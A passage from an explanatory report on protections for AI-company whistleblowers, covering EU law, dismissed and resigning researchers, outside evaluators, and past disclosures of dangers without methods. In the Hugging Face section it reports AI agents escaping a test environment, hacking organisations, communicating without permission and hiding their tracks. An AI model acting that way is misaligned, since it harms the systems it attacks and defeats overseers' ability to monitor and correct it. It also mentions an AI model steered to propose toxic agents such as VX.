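The EU's Directive 2019/1937 requires member states to protect a much wider group. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, shareholders and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in their place. The person reporting must have learned of the problem through work and have reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. A breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without technically breaking it.

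Since August 2, 2026, EU whistleblower law has expressly protected reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, an employee had to connect her concern with another subject the law covered, such as product safety or data protection. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. A company that releases a model that can forge software updates, with a filter that nobody has properly tested, might well breach the duty to assess and reduce risks. An employee in Dublin could therefore report the release as a breach of law, while in most American states it would be dangerous but not illegal.

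The European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and receive follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. Someone in California could use the tool too, but probably could not enforce the directive's protection against an American employer, because the directive works through the laws of the member states.

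The directive encourages people to report inside the company first but lets them go straight to the authorities. It also protects public disclosure, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The person has already reported to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
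- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the authorities would expose her to retaliation or are unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because they are colluding with the company.

Judith could not wait three months for an answer, so she would have to rely on the second condition. Attackers who obtained the model could do lasting damage, but the company might argue that a danger ten weeks away is not imminent.

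Someone who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This would probably protect Judith's single page but not her code, because people can see what the company did without it. The directive therefore comes close to letting people break secrecy only to give warning. If the company punishes Judith, it has to prove that it had other reasons. Member states must provide full compensation and penalise retaliation, though the amounts vary.

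The directive does not affect national or EU rules on classified information, so a German official who leaked a classified model evaluation would have to rely on German law for any defence. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so an intelligence agency's use of such a system would not breach the Act.

Human-rights law sometimes also protects disclosures about lawful conduct. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Raphaël Halet, a former employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements. The arrangements were legal, but the court held that the public interest in the debate outweighed the harm to PwC, and that even a fine of 1,000 euros violated his freedom of expression. Britain is also bound by the European Convention on Human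 Rights, which the court applied. The judgment helps people who warn about lawful dangers, but courts weigh each case only after the disclosure, and Halet had to fight for years to win his.

### Danger that breaks no law

The biggest gap in American whistleblower law concerns serious dangers that a company creates without breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. Federal protection for private employees generally covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of violations.

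Because of this gap, a company can also benefit from promising less. Employees who accused OpenAI of misleading investors relied on its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company made no commitments, its staff would have nothing to report, however dangerous its models were. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish frameworks, but the companies still decide much of their content.

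The "substantial and specific danger" standard would fill most of the gap, and courts have applied it for decades in cases about federal employees. Judith would do fairly well on the three factors from the Chambers case. The harm could be severe and could begin soon, though its likelihood depends on the untested filter.

### Objections to wider protection

Companies worry that wider protection would expose their trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret at all, that whistleblowers can show secrets only to officials when they need them as evidence, and that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets. This answer is stronger for laws like the proposed federal Act, which protect only confidential reports, than for laws that protect public disclosure. It also depends on a government office being able to keep a method safe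 from spies.

A broad standard may also attract weak complaints. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could report a vague danger beforehand, then claim retaliation. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, notes that the SEC's whistleblower office has complained of frivolous claims for rewards. The problem could be worse with AI, because few officials can tell a real AI danger from an exaggerated one. Requiring a reasonable belief and a specific danger would screen out some of these complaints, but agencies would still need technical staff to assess the rest.

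Employees may also bypass managers who would have fixed the problem. Debevoise describes how a Justice Department programme rewards people only for information the government does not already have, which encourages them to go to prosecutors before their employer. A law that only protects people from retaliation would create much less of this incentive, because most of it comes from the rewards. A company can also encourage internal reporting by acting on complaints quickly.

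The opposite criticism is that even the wider American proposals protect too little, because they don't cover someone who goes to the press after every official has ignored her. Protecting public disclosure would help her, but it would also let a mistaken employee reveal a weakness to everyone. The EU's requirement that a disclosure be necessary is a reasonable compromise, though courts have had little chance to apply it to dangerous technical information.

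### Whom Judith could tell

Judith's situation differs in each column of the table. In the California column, she is a covered employee of a large frontier developer and reports that it has broken its safety framework. In the federal column, she has a clearance through an NSA contract, and officials have validly classified her finding. In the EU column, she works in Dublin and has reasonable grounds to believe that the release would breach the AI Act. In all three, she reveals the single page and keeps the code to herself.

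| Judith tells | California | US federal, classified | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Lawful if the manager has clearance and needs to know; protection from dismissal uncertain | Protected |
| A regulator | Protected if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if she tells an inspector general or the intelligence committees through the proper procedure; possibly a crime if she tells an ordinary regulator | Protected, including at the AI Office |
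| An outside evaluator | Not protected; depends on the company's permission | Possibly a crime unless the evaluator is cleared and authorised to know | Usually not protected, unless the company has appointed it to receive reports |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Possibly a crime, with no public-interest defence | Protected only if she meets a condition for public disclosure |

An outside evaluator may understand Judith's page better than the other recipients would, but none of these laws reliably protects her if she shares it with one. In California she would do better to send the page to the attorney general and the federal cybersecurity agency, and to base her report on the broken promise rather than on the danger alone.

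## What happened when AI researchers spoke out

AI researchers usually have to decide whether to speak out before any court has ruled on what the law protects. The experience of those who have already spoken out is one guide to the risks. The useful questions about each case are what the person revealed and to whom, which duty of secrecy was at stake, what the person lost by speaking, and what changed as a result. None of the main AI cases is known to have involved government secrets, so the duties were all owed to companies.

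| Who spoke | What they revealed | Duty at stake | To whom | Cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Fears about security; a planning document | Company rules on confidential information | The board; outside researchers | His job and almost $1 million in equity | Nothing clearly traceable to him |
| Thirteen signers of the Right to Warn letter, 2024 | Opinions only | None broken | The public | None known | More interest in Congress |
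| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Not public | Company rules on sensitive information | Disputed; Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety groups | Their jobs | OpenAI repeated its promise to admit evaluators |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Fears about where AI is heading | None known to be broken | The public | He gave up his job | Lawmakers took notice |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Criticism of the company's care | None known to be broken | Readers of *The Atlantic* | He gave up his job | OpenAI described its safety plans |

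### Aschenbrenner and the security memo

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relies on a report by The Information, describes him as an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

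He gave his own account on a podcast that June. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises it:

1. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep spies, especially Chinese ones, away from its models and research secrets.
2. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board.
3. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.
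4. The company later went through his communications and found a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts first.
5. OpenAI fired him, and told him that it would only have warned him if he had not written the security memo.

OpenAI objected to the document's line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said this was already the team's public position. OpenAI also accused him of being unhelpful during its investigation, because he couldn't remember everyone who had received the document.

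An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the security incident and informed the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner said he sent his memo after an incident, so he and OpenAI may have been describing different incidents.

If his version is right, OpenAI punished him more severely because he had used an approved channel, the board. Mowshowitz concludes that in that case the leak was at best a pretext. This reading is reasonable, but it depends on a conversation nobody else has described publicly. OpenAI could also have had a genuine complaint about the document and been less forgiving because of the memo.

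He lost his job shortly before his first equity was due to vest. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he refused. His career recovered unusually well, and by 2025 the investment firm he founded was managing more than $1.5 billion. An engineer without his public following probably couldn't count on a similar recovery.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. One of the OpenAI signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently refused the company's exit agreement. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The only current employee to give his name, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about but thought companies building such powerful technology should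 guarantee the right.

The signers argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than outsiders do and have little obligation to share it. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
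3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that employees should never release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns existed, employees should use it first. Until then, the signers wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

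Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the fourth principle was "obviously crazy". He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets, some of which could be dangerous, whenever they judged it right. He wrote that AI companies had long let employees worry about catastrophe in public on the understanding that nobody revealed confidential information. If staff broke that understanding, he argued, companies might trust them less.

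Achiam exaggerated how much the letter would permit, since the signers wanted staff to try other processes first and limit what they revealed. But they did not say who would decide that a process had failed, or that a disclosure was necessary. Judith could easily convince herself of both. The wording would probably still rule out publishing her code, because device makers don't need it.

Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts the fourth. He would prefer that an employee facing an extreme danger break the rule and accept the consequences, which others could soften afterwards. This approach would discourage frivolous leaks, but also serious warnings from people who cannot afford to lose their jobs.

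Achiam was largely right that companies tolerate employees who voice concerns. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying the world may need the option to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories revealed no secrets in the letter, and they asked for something the companies' leaders were willing to support.

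Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) that OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee. In Congress, Warren and Trahan asked Altman about OpenAI's whistleblower protections to help them judge whether the federal government should intervene. California later passed its AI whistleblower law, and senators proposed a national one. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing both, but elsewhere in the same document it describes the direct link as unknown, which is the better supported statement.

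### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dispute of autumn 2026 grew partly out of OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked several organisations that summer, communicated with each other without permission and tried to cover their tracks. In a letter published by the Office of Congressman Greg Casar, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the Hugging Face break-in for several days. The policy group ARI (2026), in a letter at the end of July, credited the company with reporting the break-in diligently. But Koch and two co-authors point out in a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had announced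 the breach.

OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Their report, released in late August, described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. The groups called their investigation "brief". Casar later noted in a letter to OpenAI that METR had left open whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern. Other incidents then came to light, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. Koch reports that OpenAI kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

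### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company's investigation found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled confidential information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

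A week later the three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each gave a different account of what had happened:

- **Korbak**, METR's technical contact, said OpenAI made its complaint about his communication with METR only verbally and gave no details. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies while it went on.
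- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models "monitorable", which means that people can read a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. He said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

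The three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information, which described how OpenAI's Astra model had become harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their work on the agreement between companies.

On October 22 the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the three had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, with disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI considered the app unapproved for this purpose but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

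A company cannot check afterwards what an employee shared in disappearing messages, but many people use them routinely for privacy. Whether using them counts as misconduct depends on what OpenAI had told its staff about Signal and what the messages contained.

Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but sent it something he wasn't allowed to share. OpenAI could have enforced a real rule that it had never explained clearly. Its statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns is compatible with dismissing them for how, or with whom, they raised them.

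The public does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, what the written policies required at the time or whether OpenAI had warned anyone beforehand. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and METR declined to comment to NPR. The researchers mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them. Without these facts, an outsider cannot reasonably tell whether the company enforced its rules or retaliated.

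The three lost their jobs, and Korbak said a security guard walked him out of the building. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible, although nobody has measured it. They feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR and three other groups. OpenAI had already promised, before the dismissals, to admit outside evaluators, so it is hard to tell whether the letter influenced its decision.

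### People who resigned and then warned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned about AI going rogue. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision and that his resignation caught the attention of lawmakers. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic*. Neither company is known to have accused its former employee of revealing secrets.

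In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Robinson accused OpenAI of relying on trial and error when its technology had become too capable for that. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear plants, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

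He could make this argument without confidential evidence because the Hugging Face break-in was already public. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept it secret, he could still have called the company careless, but readers would have had much less reason to believe him. Judith has no public incident to cite, so a resignation essay from her about weak digital signatures would be much less convincing.

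Resignation letters also compete for attention. In a single week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril." Such a general warning gives an engineer or a legislator little to act on.

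Coxon may have had more influence because he spoke soon after a real accident, when many people were already alarmed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him. Coxon alone shouldn't be credited with this, since the break-in itself gave Amodei and Altman a strong reason. The two men who resigned also gave up their salaries and any influence over decisions inside their companies, though resigning spared them an accusation of leaking.

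### How well approved channels work

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-ins to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. This is a clear example of an approved internal channel failing. But reporters had a reason to look for those emails only because something then went badly wrong, so the case doesn't show how often such channels fail.

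No representative survey of what happens to AI company staff who raise concerns seems to exist. AIWI has published 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. Six concern named people, all of whom tried internal channels before going outside. AIWI found some change at the company in all six cases. The changes were sometimes modest. After Shane Jones complained that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures, Microsoft updated some safety features but kept selling the product.

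Three of the six who spoke out founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

In the other 16 cases, people spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of these cases concerned OpenAI and five xAI. In one, insiders described how OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had access to the information. Anonymity therefore protects people less at an AI company than it might elsewhere.

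There is better evidence about whistleblowers in corporate fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC did. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

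The study also found that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing. In health care, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of what the government recovered, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who warns about a danger that breaks no law usually has no such reward to make up for what they lose by speaking out.

General workplace surveys can give much lower rates of retaliation. In 2013 the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, surveyed about 6,400 private-sector workers, and 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. Its successor organisation put the rate at 79% in 2020, a jump so large that changes in the survey probably explain part of it. Most of these workers had reported ordinary misconduct, such as bullying or false timesheets, to a manager. Someone who accuses executives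 of endangering the public probably faces a greater risk of retaliation.

### Why the known cases mislead

Collections of known cases leave out most employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem, which can make retaliation look far more common than it is.

Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns and their employers punish 50 of them, or 5%. If one in five of the punished employees becomes publicly known, there are 10 public cases. If one in a hundred of the other 950 becomes known, there are about 10 more. Someone studying only the public cases would conclude that employers punish half of the people who speak up, ten times the true rate.

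The same selection makes them seem more influential than they were. People remember a disclosure that came before a new law or a cancelled product, and forget the ones that nobody acted on. AIWI's finding that all six named cases led to change is therefore weak evidence that a typical warning would do so. A law may also have had several causes. California's legislators, for example, had seen years of public argument about AI risk as well as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

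Studies can also undercount retaliation, because some of it stays hidden. A manager can give a critic a poor review or leave her out of important meetings, and a settlement can stop her from talking about it. The 82% in the fraud study is probably still too high for employees in general, but nobody knows by how much, and Judith would be unwise to assume that her own risk is close to 5%.

### Are outside evaluators a safe route?

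The Right to Warn signers wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR and similar groups have that expertise, and in autumn 2026 the leading companies promised to give them more access. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 the main American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The White House said on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

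These promises are mainly about letting outsiders examine models and safety controls. A company can keep them without giving a worried employee any right to approach the auditor. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", which gives an employee nothing to enforce in court. Two days after the accord, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed METR's contact. Koch argues that a voluntary system lets a company share what it wants and hide the rest.

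OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are an example of embedded evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. METR can set its own priorities, but only for a selected training run and within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

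Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, has published the most about what it may disclose. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

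This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a method that should stay secret. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, managers could learn from the request what an employee has said, and in a team of six they might easily guess who said it.

Auditors of US public companies have a stronger position than AI evaluators. If an auditor reports to the board that managers have failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the company has one business day to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so. No comparable rule requires an AI evaluator to tell a regulator when a company ignores a dangerous finding.

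An employee whose job includes working with an evaluator can still usefully disclose concerns to it if she has clear written limits, including on which messaging apps she may use. Korbak and his colleagues have asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A company could go further by letting any employee contact the evaluator confidentially, promising not to try to identify her, and allowing the evaluator to report an unresolved danger to a named government office.

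Without such terms, Judith would take a serious risk by giving her single page to an evaluator at her company. She might be safer suggesting, in an authorised interview, that the evaluator test whether the model can forge digital signatures. With enough access and $40,000 of computing, the evaluator could then find the weakness without relying on her word. Even that suggestion could break her managers' instruction not to discuss the finding outside the team.

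## Whether a danger can be made public without the method

People who would let Judith publish her single page but not her code assume that the page can convince device makers without helping attackers much. Doing both is easier for some dangers than for others. Cryptography is a good recent comparison. Anthropic published two attacks in full in July 2026, then withheld the details of more serious weaknesses in December.

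### Anthropic's two disclosures

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its Mythos model found. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a future US standard, which experts had reviewed for two years. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The second attack was on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far too slow to use.

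Anthropic notified HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies. On July 28 it published both papers, with working demonstration code for HAWK. It could publish this much because no product used HAWK and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic still kept the model itself from the public.

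The December weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on every day. Anthropic's joint statement with OpenAI named no algorithm and gave no methods. The NSA and two other agencies had been just as vague on December 2, when they said that discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

| | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | HAWK's designers could see exactly what was wrong, and users had nothing to replace | Everyone could start moving to newer standards, but officials did not say which systems were weakest |
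| Attackers | Had working code for a scheme that protected nothing | Knew that weaknesses existed, but not how to exploit them |
| Sceptics | Could read the papers and run the HAWK code | Had to trust the companies and the agencies |

Withholding the method in December made the warning much harder for sceptics to check. Even with the full AES attack to examine, two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The companies were bringing forward the expensive replacement of their own systems by years, which gave outsiders one other reason to believe them. The NSA's reputation helped too. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptography researcher called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

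In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that would immediately affect real systems. The December statement is a partial answer, and it is the better precedent for Judith because phones and laptops already depend on the signatures her company's model can forge.

### How the vague warning became specific

The NSA had to tell the operators of sensitive government systems what to replace, and its guidance listed several encryption methods to find and remove, including some that protect ordinary websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, compared the list with the agency's earlier advice. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the weakness was probably in elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which secures much of the web. The security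 expert Bruce Schneier drew a similar conclusion in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) and added that a "reliable source" had named one such curve, P-256. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes how the rumours had narrowed by December 5 from "encryption is broken" to a claim about this one family.

Some experts thought this read too much into the list. The timeline in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) includes cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's objection that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an omission does not mean that an algorithm is unsafe. Neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed the target. But on December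 3 Google announced that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organisations that vouch for websites, and by the end of that week an attacker could have made a good guess about where to look.

The list revealed so much because it told defenders what to replace first, which can't be done without hinting at where the weakness is. The method apparently stayed secret, which matters most. Hiding the target probably gained only a few days, during which a small company knew less about what to replace than an expert who could interpret the NSA's hints. The agencies would probably have done better to name the target when they published the list.

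The vagueness also caused confusion. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that Matthew Prince told people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Valsorda pointed out that the NSA had not listed RSA. The headline of *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) goes well beyond what the NSA said. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

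Bitcoin fell about 13% on December 3, to its lowest price since August 2024. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributed the fall "in significant part" to fears about cryptography. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) relays a report that also mentioned movements of very old bitcoin and talk of higher American interest rates as possible causes. A more precise warning might not have calmed the market, since bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve.

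Defenders acted even though the method had not been made public. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Cloudflare moved its target for completing the switch from 2029 to 2027, and Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from February 2027. This suggests that a warning can work without the method, but Cloudflare had received a private briefing, so its response does not show that a vague public warning is enough on its own.

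### The nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a secret weapons institute in Moscow, where his job was to check for escaped traces that foreign spies could detect. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new, more powerful class of nerve agents, but they did not include a formula. The work had continued while Russia negotiated a treaty to ban chemical weapons.

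Mirzayanov's article is a good example of a danger made public without its method. The authorities arrested him that October and tried him in a closed court in 1994, but dropped the case within months after protests at home and abroad. The prosecution made his warning more believable, since governments don't usually charge people with revealing secrets that don't exist.

It was less successful at controlling the weapons. The treaty banned all chemical weapons in general terms, but its lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor left out the new agents, now known as Novichok. Mirzayanov moved to the United States and in 2008 published chemical structures in a memoir, *State Secrets*. He argued that the treaty could not properly control substances it did not name. In a leaked 2009 cable, the State Department told diplomats not to start conversations about the book, which suggests that American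 officials feared drawing attention to it.

In 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, whose officials replied that the formula was public and that other countries could have made the poison. Member states added these agents to the treaty's lists only in 2019, after the attack and eleven years after the memoir.

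The book gave Russia nothing it lacked, and making a usable weapon takes much more than a structure. But publication made it easier for a guilty government to deny responsibility, and it did not get the lists changed for a decade. The treaty's experts needed the structures far more than the public did. Mirzayanov could have given them the structures privately, although he had good reason to doubt that they would act.

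### The router talk

Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems, a company that looked for flaws in other firms' products. He found that an attacker could take control of the Cisco routers that carry much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had thought an attacker could do no worse than crash them. Cisco had fixed the particular flaw in April 2005, but many customers had not installed the update because they did not know how serious the flaw was.

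Lynn was due to present his work at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that July. His employer and Cisco decided to cancel the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, leaving out the code others would have needed to repeat the attack. The two companies sued him the same day. He settled the next day and agreed not to discuss the material again, though copies of his slides were already spreading online.

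Lynn's disclosure fits the third view fairly well. A fix existed, customers needed a reason to install it, and he withheld the most dangerous part. Cisco issued a public advisory two days after the talk. However, hackers at another conference in the city now knew the attack was possible, even though they had no code from Lynn, and Reuters reported that they spent that weekend trying to reproduce it.

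Judith's position is harder than Lynn's. A careful network manager could protect a router the evening Lynn spoke, but device makers would need about a year to replace the signatures in Judith's case.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the teams' conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

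Redaction soon caused a practical problem because laboratories that monitor wild and farmed birds wanted to know which genetic changes to look for. Those changes were also what a wrongdoer would most want to know, so officials tried to design a system that would give the details only to people with a legitimate need. They had to decide which of the hundreds of laboratories in dozens of countries qualified, and how to stop them all from passing the details on. American export and freedom-of-information laws made this harder.

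In February 2012 a group of mostly flu experts met at the World Health Organization and favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to share the details selectively. The American board then examined revised versions of the papers. At the end of March it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer, Fouchier's only after the Dutch government granted an export licence.

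Fouchier had also announced his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board acted, so redaction could no longer hide that such a virus was possible. It would also have hidden the genetic changes from defenders as well as wrongdoers. Judith's case is easier in this respect, because device makers can replace a signature without knowing how the model forges it.

### The toxic molecules

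Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, used an AI model to design possible medicines and normally steered it away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on new weapons technology, its researchers steered it toward them. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, reports that in less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. It scored some of the new molecules as more toxic than known weapons.

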